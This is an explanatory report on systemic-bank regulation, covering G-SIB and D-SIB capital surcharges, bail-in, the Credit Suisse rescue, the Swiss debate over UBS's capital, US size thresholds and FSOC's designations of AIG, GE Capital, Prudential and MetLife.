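| Assets | 1,000 | 934 | 934 |
| Deposits and other borrowing | 868 | 868 | 868 |
| Long-term TLAC debt | 66 | 66 | 6 |
| CET1 | 66 | 0 | 60 |
| CET1 ratio (risk-weighted assets unchanged) | 11% | 0% | 10% |

The loss wipes out the shareholders. The authorities cancel their shares and issue new ones to the bondholders in exchange for $60 billion of debt, a step known as bail-in. The bondholders now own a bank with a 10% CET1 ratio, and depositors can still use their accounts.

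In a large international group, the authorities would usually do this only at the parent company, which issues the debt. The subsidiaries pass their losses up to the parent and keep operating. Countries that host major subsidiaries want some of the protection held locally in advance. Under the international standard, they can require 75% to 90% of what the local business would need if it were itself a G-SIB.

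Bail-in raises no cash, because the bondholders paid for their bonds years earlier. If depositors in the example tried to withdraw $200 billion the next morning, the bank would still need someone to lend to it, whatever its capital ratio.

### Leverage, planning and supervision

The leverage ratio compares tier 1 capital with total exposures, without risk weights. Tier 1 capital is CET1 plus additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which have no repayment date and which the bank must write off or convert into shares if it gets into serious trouble. The minimum ratio is 3%, and the Basel Committee adds a buffer for G-SIBs equal to half their surcharge, so a bank with a 2% surcharge needs 4%.

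The United States used to require a flat leverage buffer of 2% for G-SIBs and a leverage ratio of 6% at their deposit-taking subsidiaries. Regulators replaced both with the Basel approach in a final rule published on 1 December (Federal Register, 2025). The buffer is now half the method 1 surcharge, capped at 1% for the subsidiaries. JPMorgan Chase, whose method 1 surcharge is 2.5%, now needs a ratio of 4.25% instead of 5%, and its main bank needs 4% instead of 6%.

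Federal Reserve staff explained the change in a memo to the board, *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards* (Aiken, Hewko and colleagues, 2025). They argued that a leverage requirement should be a backstop. When it is the binding requirement, a bank needs as much capital for a US government bond as for a risky loan, so it has a reason to trade fewer government bonds and make riskier loans. Critics replied that the change would weaken the banks without helping the government bond market.

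The staff estimated that the groups' tier 1 requirements would fall by only $13 billion, or less than 2%, because their risk-weighted requirements would still apply. The subsidiaries' requirements would fall by $219 billion, but almost all of that capital would have to stay within the groups. The estimated 16% fall in required long-term debt would matter more for bail-in.

The case for a backstop is reasonable, but a backstop is most useful when the risk weights are wrong. Silicon Valley Bank lost heavily on long-term government-backed bonds, which have very low risk weights. Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that the rule could let G-SIBs take more risks of this kind.

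G-SIBs must also prepare for resolution, which means managing a bank's failure so that its essential services continue and taxpayers do not bear the losses. The home supervisor and the main foreign authorities form a crisis management group for each bank, which writes a resolution plan. Senior regulators review each year whether the plan would work.

Supervisors also expect more of a G-SIB's risk management, internal controls and data, according to the FSB. For example, the bank should be able to work out quickly how much its whole group has lent to a company that is about to collapse.

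### The FSB's evaluation

The most thorough official assessment is the FSB's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021), which covers the surcharges, TLAC, supervision and resolution planning together. It uses market prices, balance sheets, interviews and a survey of national authorities. To separate the effect of the reforms from general trends, it compares how G-SIBs, domestic systemically important banks (D-SIBs) and other banks changed after 2012.

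G-SIBs' tier 1 capital rose from 6–9% of risk-weighted assets in 2012, depending on the region, to around 14% or more in 2019. Their leverage ratios rose from 2.5–4% to 5–6.5%. Designated banks increased their capital ratios by more than other banks did.

Little of this improvement shows up in share prices. The market value of the banks' equity, as a fraction of their assets, stayed roughly constant after the reforms. This could mean that the banks are less safe than their accounts suggest. The FSB's alternative explanation is that investors expect lower profits because the banks have lost part of the implicit subsidy that expected rescues provide. Share prices alone cannot show which explanation is right.

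One way to estimate the subsidy is with credit default swaps (CDS), which insure lenders against a borrower's default. A rescue usually protects lenders more than shareholders, so share prices better indicate how likely the bank is to get into trouble. If CDS on the bank's debt cost less than its share price implies, the gap may reflect an expected rescue.

Most of the evaluation's estimates show that this advantage fell after 2012. Earlier studies estimate that it fell from its crisis peak by between 0.09 and 3.5 percentage points of borrowing costs. But it did not fall below its pre-crisis level, and most of the earlier studies found that it was still higher. Before 2007, lenders underestimated the risks of lending to any bank, so expecting a rescue did little to lower borrowing costs. This makes the comparison with the pre-crisis level weaker evidence against the reforms.

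Comparing a parent company with its operating bank gives more convincing evidence. If the group fails, the usual plan is for the parent's bondholders to take losses while the operating bank's lenders do not. Since 2014, insuring the parent's debt against default has become more expensive relative to insuring the operating bank's, as expected if investors believe the plan will be followed. The two companies have the same management and business, so differences between groups cannot explain the gap.

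The advantage grew again in early 2020, when the pandemic began. All four of the evaluation's updated estimates rose, two of them by a statistically significant amount. One, based on share returns, rose by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points. Investors apparently still thought banks were more likely to be rescued in a general crisis than when only one was in trouble.

Total credit grew about as fast as the economy, and other lenders made up for any reduction in lending by G-SIBs, much as the US data on corporate loans suggest. Under assumptions the FSB calls conservative, the benefit of fewer and milder crises exceeded the cost of more expensive loans.

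The evaluation notes that it often could not determine what caused a change, because other reforms and very low interest rates arrived at the same time. It also had few failures of large banks to study. Governments were still using public money to support smaller banks, and the average G-SIB still had more than a thousand subsidiaries in over 40 jurisdictions.

Hellwig's *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* (2021) criticised the draft evaluation for viewing equity too narrowly. A bank with plenty of equity can absorb a loss without hurriedly selling assets or cutting its lending, which protects other firms even if the bank was never close to failing. On this argument, the evaluation understated the case for more capital.

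### How investors read the label

Investors could take a bank's place on the G-SIB list as a sign that it is safer, that it faces extra costs, or that its government will not let it fail. These interpretations should affect prices differently. If investors expect extra capital costs, the bank's share price should fall, and the cost of insuring its debt should fall or stay the same. If they expect a rescue, the insurance should become cheaper without the share price falling. If they decide that a rescue has become less likely, the insurance should become more expensive.

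According to the FSB's review, studies of short-term price movements generally find that investors reacted to new rules, designations and bail-ins as if rescues had become less likely. For example, when European governments agreed their position on stricter bank rules in 2018, bank shares fell and the cost of insuring bank debt rose. This fits a smaller chance of rescue better than a simple increase in banks' costs.

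Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt (2015) found that the new G-SIB regulation lowered the affected banks' share prices, but that officially naming the banks partly offset the fall. Investors may have taken the naming as confirmation that a government would rescue them.

Studies like these can detect an effect only when a designation surprises investors. Investors already knew in 2011 that JPMorgan Chase was important, and since then they have been able to predict much of each year's list from published data. The first list also came out during the euro debt crisis, when bank shares were moving sharply for other reasons.

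Longer-run evidence suggests that the implicit government guarantee has weakened, at least in the United States. The Financial Services Forum, a bank lobby group, cites research from Stanford and the Australian National University that found higher funding costs for US G-SIBs after 2007. The Forum presents this as an objection to the FSB's findings on subsidies, but successful reform would also raise these costs. Rating agencies still consider bailouts more likely in the Middle East, Latin America and most of Asia than elsewhere.

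### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse had been losing its clients' trust for years. Its supervisor, FINMA (2023), blamed a poorly executed strategy, repeated scandals and management errors. In the first half of October 2022, after rumours on social media that the bank was insolvent, clients withdrew up to 12–15 billion Swiss francs (CHF) a day.

The bank had entered that month with CHF 230 billion of cash and easily sold assets. This was 180% of what the international liquidity rule required, which implies an estimate of about CHF 128 billion for withdrawals in a month of severe stress. At October's fastest pace, clients would have withdrawn that much in about ten days. The withdrawals slowed, and the bank got through without central bank help.

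They resumed in March 2023, in the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Credit Suisse had delayed its annual report, and a large shareholder publicly ruled out investing more. On 15 March, Credit Suisse asked the Swiss National Bank for CHF 50 billion, and the central bank and FINMA announced that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. By 19 March, FINMA considered it no longer viable because it was running out of cash, although its capital ratios were still above the required levels.

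That day UBS agreed to buy Credit Suisse. The government used an emergency decree to suspend the shareholders' right to vote on the deal. It also guaranteed up to CHF 9 billion of losses on certain assets, beyond the first CHF 5 billion, which UBS would bear. The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) describes both the sale and the resolution that FINMA had ready that weekend.

| | Sale to UBS | Prepared resolution |
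|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Received CHF 3 billion of UBS shares | Would have lost everything |
| AT1 bondholders (CHF 16 billion) | Lost everything | Would have lost everything |
| Holders of bail-in bonds (over CHF 50 billion) | Lost nothing | Would have become the new owners |
| New central bank loans available | CHF 100 billion with a state guarantee, and CHF 100 billion without | CHF 100 billion with a state guarantee |
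| State guarantee for losses on assets | CHF 9 billion | None planned |

After the resolution, Credit Suisse would have reopened with a CET1 ratio of about 44%. The ratio would have been so high because the bank still had most of its old capital, and the conversion would have added more than CHF 50 billion. The bank's immediate problem was a lack of cash, so even the prepared resolution needed a state-guaranteed loan.

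The Swiss authorities judged that the sale was more likely to calm clients and markets. They doubted that clients would return to a recapitalised Credit Suisse, and feared that large losses for bondholders would spread to other banks. BusinessLIVE (2023) reported that the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, also did not want Switzerland to be the first country to experiment with closing a global bank. A Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) held the bank's directors and executives responsible for the collapse, saying that they had defied repeated interventions by FINMA. It did not find that misconduct by the authorities had caused the crisis.

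The FSB concluded that its framework was sound because it had given the authorities a workable alternative, which foreign regulators had confirmed they were ready to support. FINMA's chief executive, Urban Angehrn, made a similar argument in the regulator's annual report on five Swiss banks, quoted by Swissinfo, pointing out that these options had not existed ten years earlier. The Swiss government's Expert Group on Banking Stability, however, thought the rescue had raised questions about whether the too-big-to-fail rules were viable.

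The plan probably did help. FINMA says it would have carried out the plan if the talks with UBS had failed, so the government did not have to choose between nationalising the bank and letting it collapse. Taxpayers also lost nothing, because UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August 2023 without using it.

But TLAC is also supposed to make bondholders watch a bank's risks, which they will do only if they expect to lose money when it fails. When Credit Suisse became the first G-SIB to reach that point, these bondholders lost nothing, while taxpayers stood behind the buyer. This happened even though Credit Suisse had earned full marks for its resolution planning only months before the rescue, according to Al Arabiya English's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). The FSB was also reviewing its own framework, but whether clients would have trusted the reopened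 bank was never tested.

The AT1 bonds did absorb losses, but the courts have not settled whether FINMA was entitled to write them off. A Swiss court cancelled the write-down in October 2025, which could leave UBS owing billions (Clancy and Wilkes, 2025, *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse's AT1 debt*). The case was still before the Federal Supreme Court a year later (Bilanz, 2026, *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*). By then, the same court had upheld the government's cancellation of Credit Suisse bonuses, overturning a lower court that had read the government's emergency powers more narrowly.

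The Swiss authorities could decline to use the resolution plan because UBS, a larger Swiss bank, was able to buy Credit Suisse. If UBS failed, no Swiss bank would be big enough to buy it.

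## How do countries designate banks that matter mainly at home?

A bank too small to be a G-SIB can still do great harm to its home country if it fails. National authorities designate such banks as domestic systemically important banks (D-SIBs) and set capital surcharges for them. The Basel Committee gave the authorities principles rather than a formula, and surcharges differ considerably between countries.

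### Small in the world, large at home

Iceland's three biggest banks failed within days of each other in October 2008. Their combined assets were less than a third of Lehman Brothers', but about ten times Iceland's annual GDP. The currency collapsed, and the government had to borrow from the IMF and neighbouring countries.

Shares of worldwide totals cannot identify banks that matter mainly at home. A hypothetical bank with €100 billion of exposures would score 9 points for size on the Basel Committee's scale. If all the banks in its home country have €500 billion of exposures in total, its national share is 20%, which would score 2,000 points on the same scale.

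The Basel Committee's *A framework for dealing with domestic systemically important banks* (2012) sets out twelve principles for these banks. The committee needed a detailed formula to rank G-SIBs consistently across borders, but it thought national financial systems differed too much to rank domestic banks the same way.

Under the principles, each authority judges how much harm a bank's failure would do to the domestic economy. It considers the bank's size, interconnectedness, substitutability and complexity, but chooses its own weights and can add other factors. The committee's example is size relative to GDP, which could lead a small country to designate a bank when a large country would not designate one of the same size.

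Authorities also set the surcharge themselves. They must document their reasoning, set higher surcharges for more important banks, and accept only CET1 capital to meet them. The committee says a country might set a higher surcharge than another would for a similar bank because its banking sector is larger relative to GDP or dominated by a few banks.

A bank on both the global and the domestic list must meet the higher of the two surcharges, not their sum. Germany's regulator has set a domestic surcharge of 2% for Deutsche Bank, whose G-SIB surcharge is 1%, so the bank must meet 2%. Its move to a lower G-SIB bucket in 2025 therefore did not reduce its overall requirement.

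When a bank operates in several countries, the home authority assesses the whole group, partly because its government may have to pay for the foreign operations if the group fails. A host authority assesses the local subsidiary. The host's assessment matters in places like New Zealand, where Australia's four largest banks own the four largest local banks.

The home and host authorities can each want the same capital held in their own country. Suppose a host requires a subsidiary to hold another $2 billion of capital, and the parent provides it by buying new shares in the subsidiary. The group has no more capital than before, but $2 billion of the parent's money is now tied up abroad. The Basel Committee therefore wants the host to consult the home authority first, explain its reasons and say how the bank could reduce the requirement. The home authority should also check that the parent has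 enough capital on a stand-alone basis.

### Five national systems

| System | Who decides | Criteria | Banks | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | National authorities; the European Central Bank (ECB) can raise surcharges in the banking union | Ten mandatory indicators in four equal categories; cutoff of 350 points out of 10,000, which countries can set between 275 and 425 | About 130 in the banking union | Up to 3%, or more with the European Commission's approval; ECB floor of 0.25–1.5%, depending on the score |
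| Canada | Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions | Size, links to other financial firms, role in domestic markets | 6 | 1% for all |
| India | Reserve Bank of India | Size (40%); interconnectedness, substitutability and complexity (20% each); assesses banks larger than 2% of GDP | 3 | 0.2–0.8% |
| Australia | Australian Prudential Regulation Authority | The four Basel factors, with supervisory judgement | 4 | 1% for all |
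| Switzerland | Swiss National Bank, after consulting the supervisor FINMA | Size, interconnectedness, substitutability of domestic services | 4 | Rises with total exposures and domestic market share |

These surcharges do not match the banks' importance at home. State Bank of India, which does about a fifth of the country's bank lending, has a surcharge of 0.8%. National Bank of Canada, the smallest of the six Canadian banks, has a surcharge of 1%, the same as Royal Bank of Canada, which is several times larger. A flat rate is predictable, but it gives a D-SIB no reason to become less important unless it can leave the list. It also fits poorly with the principle that more important banks should have more capital.

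Surcharges vary even within the EU, where every country starts from the same indicators. The European Banking Authority reported in 2020 that national authorities set quite different surcharges for banks with similar scores, and it saw merit in an EU-wide minimum. The ECB already had a minimum for the banking union and raised it from 2024.

Some of this variation is justified, because a score measures a bank's share of its national banking system. A bank that scores 1,000 makes up roughly a tenth of that system. Its assets equal about 40% of GDP in a country where banking assets are four times GDP, but only about 10% in a country where they equal GDP. The first country has good reason to set a higher surcharge. This partly explains India's low rates, since its banking sector is much smaller relative to its economy than Canada's.

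Other differences come from the rules themselves. In the EU, the surcharge on a subsidiary of another EU bank generally cannot exceed its parent's by more than one percentage point. If the parent's is 0.5%, a subsidiary that dominates banking in a small country faces at most 1.5%, while a locally owned rival of equal importance could face 3%. Under the 2012 principles, ownership should not affect how a bank is treated. The cap protects cross-border groups from excessive surcharges in host countries, but those countries bear more of the risk.

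Comparing surcharges alone can also mislead, because countries use other buffers for similar purposes. Canada's six D-SIBs must meet a separate Domestic Stability Buffer, whose range the regulator widened to 0–4% in 2022. A Canadian bank's full requirement can therefore be well above that of a European bank with a larger D-SIB surcharge.

### Switzerland and UBS

UBS is only in the second G-SIB bucket, but its assets are considerably larger than Switzerland's annual GDP. JPMorgan Chase is far bigger, yet its assets equal less than a fifth of US GDP. After UBS took over Credit Suisse in 2023, the Swiss government concluded that the country's existing rules left a gap at the parent bank.

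The gap concerns foreign subsidiaries, which UBS's Swiss parent bank owns and counts among its assets. The parent currently funds about 45% of their value with CET1 and can fund the rest with debt. When a subsidiary loses value, the parent's CET1 falls by the full loss, but the CET1 it needs for the subsidiary falls by less than half that amount.

The first row below shows the example of a $10 billion loss from the Federal Department of Finance's *Implementation of too-big-to-fail measures* (2026). The other rows apply the same arithmetic to other levels of backing.

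| CET1 backing | Fall in CET1 ($bn) | Fall in CET1 needed for subsidiaries ($bn) | Gap ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 10 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 80% | 10 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 10 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 10 | 10.0 | 0 |

The parent has to fill the gap with capital that was protecting it against other risks. A troubled bank may therefore be unable to sell a foreign subsidiary at a loss, even if the sale would help it recover. The government says Credit Suisse had this problem.

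In September 2025 the Swiss government, the Federal Council (2025), opened a consultation on requiring 100% backing. It sent a bill to parliament in April 2026. According to Family Wealth Report, the requirement would start at 65% and rise by five percentage points a year. The Swiss National Bank (2026) called full backing proportionate, and FINMA (2026) urged parliament to adopt the measures in full.

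The Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026) estimates that the bill and related changes would raise the parent's CET1 requirement by about $20 billion. UBS would have to add only about $9 billion of this, because it already has more capital than it needs. The group's CET1 ratio would be about 15.5%, similar to those of its international competitors.

UBS (2026) put the effect at $22 billion and objected that the bill insures against an unrealistic event, in which every foreign subsidiary loses all its value at once. It added that the government was disregarding the bank's bail-in bonds. In its response to the consultation, reported in FX News Group's *UBS responds to Federal Council’s consultation on amendment to the Banking Act*, UBS also complained that the plan went far beyond the government's 2024 proposal and would put the bank at a disadvantage.

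The first objection doesn't address the government's argument, because the gap opens with the first dollar of losses. Bail-in bonds don't address it either, because the bill is meant to help a bank recover before the authorities step in. UBS has a stronger argument about cost.

The government commissioned two estimates of that cost. Zimmermann, an expert, calculated that each additional $10 billion of CET1 would cost UBS $320 million a year, and the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal put it at $560 million. Zimmermann assumed that investors accept lower returns from a safer bank, while Alvarez & Marsal assumed that they do not, partly because lenders already expect the state to rescue UBS. If lenders do expect a rescue, some of the cost to UBS is the loss of a taxpayer subsidy, which is a cost to the bank's owners but not to the country.

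On 1 September 2026, a committee of the Council of States, the upper house, proposed a compromise that required 50% backing with CET1 and allowed AT1 bonds for the rest. UBS welcomed it as an alternative to the government's "extreme proposals". Its chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, called using some AT1 bonds "bearable", according to Swissinfo's *Grudging UBS support for capital compromise before vote* (2026). But under the compromise, a $10 billion loss would still have left a CET1 gap of $5 billion. The Federal Department of Finance had already rejected AT1 bonds for this purpose because they convert or lose their value only when the CET1 ratio drops to 7%, the bank is no longer viable or the state steps in.

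On 23 September, the full upper house instead chose 90% CET1 backing (Siegert, 2026, *What the too-big-to-fail Swiss parliament vote means for UBS*). On 24 November, the lower house's committee rejected full backing by 17 votes to 7 and supported the 90% figure by 13 to 12, with a large minority preferring 80%. UBS expects the 90% rule to require about $16 billion of additional CET1, according to Colliander (2026) in *Bakslag för UBS*. Based on the two cost estimates, that would come to roughly $510 million to $900 million a year. UBS calls the rule a "further excessive tightening" in *Banking stability in Switzerland* (2026).

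Backing of 90% would close more than four-fifths of the present gap, so the government went too far in dismissing partial backing as ineffective. A very large loss would still reduce the parent's other capital, though. The committee also wants the government to study another way of valuing the subsidiaries, which could reduce the amount UBS needs.

The lower house was due to vote in December 2026. If its version differs from the upper house's, the bill goes back to the upper house and the decision is delayed until 2027. The Social Democrats have hinted that they might call a referendum if parliament weakens the rules.

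UBS could also leave Switzerland. In September it discussed moving its headquarters, for example through a merger with a foreign bank, and the American investor Artisan Partners urged it to go. *‘Switzerland has spoken’. Will UBS leave?* (Foy, 2026) describes less drastic options, including keeping more capital and shrinking abroad. A move would end Switzerland's control over the group's capital, but Swiss authorities, as host regulators, could still set requirements for the Swiss business.

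### Size tiers in the United States

The United States has no D-SIB list. Only its eight G-SIBs face a surcharge for systemic importance, and other large banks fall into tiers with progressively lighter rules. In 2018 Congress raised the Dodd-Frank Act's asset threshold for stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to apply to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion.

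The Fed's 2019 rules created four categories of banks, which National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* describes as based on size and risk. A bank with at least $100 billion of assets can, for example, enter Category II with $75 billion of cross-border activity or Category III with $75 billion of short-term wholesale funding. Category IV banks generally face lighter liquidity rules and a supervisory stress test every two years instead of every year.

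Silicon Valley Bank was in Category IV. None of the triggers for a higher category counted uninsured deposits.

In January 2026 the Fed's Michelle Bowman suggested adjusting the thresholds for GDP growth, including inflation. Banking Dive reports that two senior Republicans in the House of Representatives, French Hill and Andy Barr, proposed similar indexing in a bill package the same day. The analysis in *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* put the increase at 41.8%, which implies the following thresholds:

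| Category | Asset threshold now ($bn) | After indexing ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| I | None (the eight G-SIBs) | None |
| II | 700 | 993 |
| III | 250 | 355 |
| IV | 100 | 142 |

Five banks would leave Category III, and Synchrony and Flagstar would fall below the lowest threshold. Bowman told Congress in June that the Fed was updating its thresholds (Roland, 2026, *US Fed updating regulatory, supervisory thresholds, Bowman says*). She has also suggested that regulators may need something more nuanced than asset size alone (American Banker, *Bowman details regulatory relief agenda for community banks*).

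Indexing suits a domestic standard because the harm a bank's failure does depends partly on the size of the economy around it. Choosing the starting point is harder. US GDP has roughly doubled since 2010, so if Congress had indexed Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold, it would now be slightly above the $100 billion at which Category IV already begins. Raising the Category IV threshold to $142 billion would exclude a bank the size of Signature, even with its size adjusted for economic growth since 2023. Yet the authorities judged Signature's failure dangerous enough to invoke the systemic risk exception.

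## Why did the United States designate AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife?

In 2008 the Federal Reserve rescued AIG, an insurer that a list of banks would have left out. Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets FSOC, the council of US financial regulators, place such nonbanks under the Federal Reserve's supervision. FSOC designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013 and MetLife in 2014. None of these designations is still in force, because MetLife overturned its designation in court and FSOC released the other three companies.

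### What section 113 allows

FSOC can designate a nonbank if the company's material financial distress could threaten US financial stability, or if the scale, concentration or mix of its business could do so even while the company is healthy. It designated all four companies on the distress ground.

Congress listed ten factors that FSOC must consider but did not say how much weight to give each. They include the company's debts, its dealings with other large financial firms, its importance as a lender, its reliance on short-term funding and how closely other agencies already regulate it. In explaining its MetLife decision, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2014) sorted the factors into six categories. Three are the 2009 criteria of size, interconnectedness and substitutability, and the others are leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulation.

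FSOC's guidance defines material financial distress as imminent danger of insolvency or default. The distress threatens stability if it would disrupt lending or markets badly enough to significantly damage the broader economy. FSOC assumes that the distress has happened while other financial firms and the economy were already weak. Like the Basel score, this test measures the harm from a failure and leaves out its probability.

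A designation needs the votes of two-thirds of FSOC's current voting members, including the Treasury secretary, which means seven votes when all ten seats are filled. FSOC first votes on a proposed designation and sends the company its reasons. The company can ask for a hearing, and FSOC must make its final decision within 60 days of the hearing. A designated company then has 30 days to sue, and a court can overturn the decision if it was "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means that FSOC had no reasoned basis for it.

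FSOC must review each designation at least once a year. Designating a company and releasing it both take a two-thirds majority, so four of the ten members can block either decision. The Treasury secretary can also block either one alone.

Designation puts the whole group under Federal Reserve supervision, and the Federal Reserve can require more capital and liquid assets, run stress tests and demand a resolution plan. This was a smaller change for AIG and GE Capital, which the Federal Reserve already supervised because they owned savings banks, and neither asked for a hearing. Prudential and MetLife had supervisors for their subsidiaries but none for the group as a whole, and each contested its proposed designation.

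### The 2012 rule

In April 2012 the Financial Stability Oversight Council adopted a rule that set out three stages of review. Stage 1 was a numerical screen. A company passed to the next stage if it had at least $50 billion of assets and crossed any one of five other thresholds:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Credit default swaps that others had written on the company's debt | $30 billion |
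| Derivative liabilities | $3.5 billion |
| Debt outstanding | $20 billion |
| Assets divided by equity | 15 |
| Debt due within a year, as a share of assets | 10% |

AIG's $48.5 billion of debt was enough by itself to move it to stage 2. In that stage, staff studied each company using public information and what other regulators already knew. In stage 3, they asked the company for documents and met its managers. MetLife handed over more than 21,000 pages, and staff met its representatives 12 times in a year.

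The screen only decided which companies FSOC would examine. Unlike the Basel formula, it produced no score that settled the outcome.

### Three ways for distress to spread

FSOC's guidance describes three channels through which one company's distress could spread to the rest of the economy. One is exposure, in which the company's lenders, trading partners and customers lose money. Lehman's default, for example, caused losses at a money market fund that held its debt.

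The asset liquidation channel covers forced sales that push prices down. For example, if an insurer's hurried sale of $20 billion of bonds lowers prices by 2%, other investors who hold $1 trillion of similar bonds lose $20 billion, even if they never dealt with the insurer.

The critical service channel covers the loss of services that customers cannot quickly replace. FSOC also considers whether the company would be hard to wind down, which could worsen the damage from any of the three channels.

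### The four decisions

| Company | Main business | Main channels | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Life, property and commercial insurance | Exposure and asset liquidation, with some risk to commercial insurance | July 2013, unanimous |
| GE Capital | Lending and leasing | Exposure and asset liquidation, with some risk to borrowers | July 2013, 9–0 |
| Prudential | Life insurance and annuities | Exposure and asset liquidation | September 2013, 7–2 |
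| MetLife | Life insurance and annuities | Exposure and asset liquidation | December 2014, 9–1 |

The chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took no part in the votes on GE Capital and Prudential.

GE Capital, the finance arm of the manufacturer General Electric, most resembled a bank. It had $549 billion of assets and lent to 57 million American consumers. In a later summary of the case for designation, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) said that GE Capital was the largest US issuer of commercial paper, which is short-term debt that companies sell to investors. It had $43 billion outstanding, much of it owned by money market funds. If GE Capital had defaulted, several of these funds might have been unable to repay a full dollar per share, and investors might have withdrawn their money from other funds that large banks also borrow from.

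AIG had abandoned most of the derivatives business that nearly destroyed it, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2013) based its decision more on the company's ordinary insurance operations. Over 18 million Americans had life insurance or retirement products from AIG, and many could withdraw their money early. The liquid assets of AIG's life insurers were only a small fraction of what customers could withdraw. AIG also insured 98% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, and some of its specialised policies would have been hard to replace quickly.

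The case for designating Prudential was weaker on exposure. FSOC acknowledged that each firm's exposure to Prudential might be small relative to that firm's capital, but argued that "aggregate exposures are significant enough that they could amplify the risk of contagion" (Carrier Management, 2013). Roy Woodall, a former Kentucky insurance regulator who held the council's seat for an insurance expert, replied that this reasoning would make any sufficiently large nonbank a threat. FSOC had always maintained that size alone was not enough for designation.

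The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding Prudential Financial, Inc* (2013) includes his dissent and one from Edward DeMarco, the acting head of the housing finance regulator. Seven members voted in favour, the minimum needed to designate the company. Prudential chose not to sue. One analyst quoted in American Banker's *Prudential Drops Attempt to Overturn Systemic Designation* warned of the risk of "going to legal war against your regulator".

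MetLife was the largest of the four, with $909 billion of assets and about 100 million customers worldwide. FSOC based its case mainly on the company's dealings with financial institutions. It relied less on the critical service channel because competitors could probably have replaced most of MetLife's products. Investors had bought about $35 billion of notes and commercial paper backed by MetLife's insurers and could refuse to renew them. FSOC calculated that a default could leave as many as 65 money market funds unable to repay a full dollar per share.

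MetLife had also lent securities in return for about $30 billion of cash. FSOC counted this as exposure, but the borrowers' direct losses would probably have been much smaller. They had given MetLife $102 in cash for every $100 of securities, so if MetLife failed, they could keep the securities and lose about $2, or roughly $600 million in total, unless the securities had fallen in price. FSOC acknowledged that its figures ignored collateral but maintained that the remaining exposures were substantial. It did not publish a net figure.

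Securities lending is a more worrying possible source of forced sales. Borrowers could return $8 billion of the securities within one business day and demand their cash, some of which MetLife had put into investments that were harder to sell. AIG ran into this problem in 2008 because it had invested such cash in mortgage securities. MetLife was less exposed, because most of the securities that borrowers could return within a day were government-backed securities that it could have sold.

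If MetLife had needed to sell more, the size of its portfolio would have made that difficult. Its US corporate bonds equalled more than four days of trading in the whole market, and its asset-backed securities more than 12 days. Selling at a tenth of the market's daily volume, to avoid pushing prices down, would have taken more than 40 trading days for the bonds and more than 120 for the asset-backed securities.

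### Could life insurance customers run?

For both Prudential and MetLife, the asset liquidation channel depended largely on customers withdrawing their money in a panic. The simplest life insurance pays out only if the insured person dies, so there is nothing to withdraw. Other policies, and many annuities, build up a cash value that customers can withdraw early or borrow against.

In his Prudential dissent, Woodall accepted that some life insurers had suffered runs. But he found no evidence for a run as large and fast as FSOC assumed, in which millions of customers left at once and all of Prudential's insurance subsidiaries failed together. Customers who cancel a policy lose their coverage and may owe taxes and penalties. Insurers can delay many payments, and regulators can freeze them. DeMarco noted that withdrawals had stayed contained even at the height of the 2007–08 crisis. John Huff,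 a state insurance commissioner without a vote on FSOC, argued that customers deciding whether to leave would compare their policy's cash value with its much larger death benefit.

FSOC answered these points in its MetLife explanation. MetLife's US insurers owed $308 billion from their general funds, and customers could withdraw about $49 billion of that with little or no penalty. FSOC argued that penalties would deter fewer customers once they doubted MetLife could pay. Suppose leaving costs a customer 5% of the cash value. A customer who sees a 30% chance of losing a fifth of the money by staying expects to lose 6%, so leaving is cheaper. FSOC also argued that delaying payments could backfire by revealing that MetLife was in trouble, which might frighten other insurers' customers.

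State guarantee schemes give policyholders less reason to run, because most of them protect at least $250,000 of annuity benefits. But other insurers fund the schemes after a failure, and could be charged only about $6.3 billion a year for life insurance and annuities. If MetLife's assets had fallen 10% short of the $308 billion, the schemes would have needed about five years of contributions to cover the gap.

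FSOC showed that a run was possible, but its public explanation did not estimate how many customers would leave. Its case was stronger for professional investors, who have no death benefit to lose and watch credit ratings closely. In August 1999, such investors demanded billions of dollars from General American Life, a Missouri insurer, within days of a credit downgrade. MetLife then bought the company.

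Woodall also voted against designating MetLife. According to MetLife's summary of his dissent in its court brief, he criticised FSOC for refusing to examine risky activities instead of the company as a whole.

### How three designations ended

The table compares each company's total assets at the end of 2012 with the latest figure before its release.

| Company | Released | Assets, end of 2012 ($bn) | Assets before release ($bn) | Change |
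|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | June 2016 | 549 | 265 | −52% |
| AIG | September 2017 | 549 | About 500 | About −9% |
| Prudential | October 2018 | 709 | 832 | +17% |

GE Capital changed in the ways FSOC had cared about. It sold or spun off about $272 billion of businesses, including all its US consumer lending. Its total short-term funding fell by 86%. Its commercial paper fell from $43 billion to $5 billion, and money market funds no longer owned any. FSOC unanimously rescinded its designation, and the Treasury secretary, Jacob Lew, called designation "a two-way process" (quoted in Lofchie, *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital*).

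Designation was probably one reason for the sales, though GE gave others. The company told investors that conditions had changed for large finance companies that rely on borrowing from markets, that buyers would value some of the businesses more than it did, and that it wanted to concentrate on manufacturing. It had started selling in 2013, but from early 2015 its managers met FSOC's staff to discuss how their plans would reduce the risks FSOC had identified.

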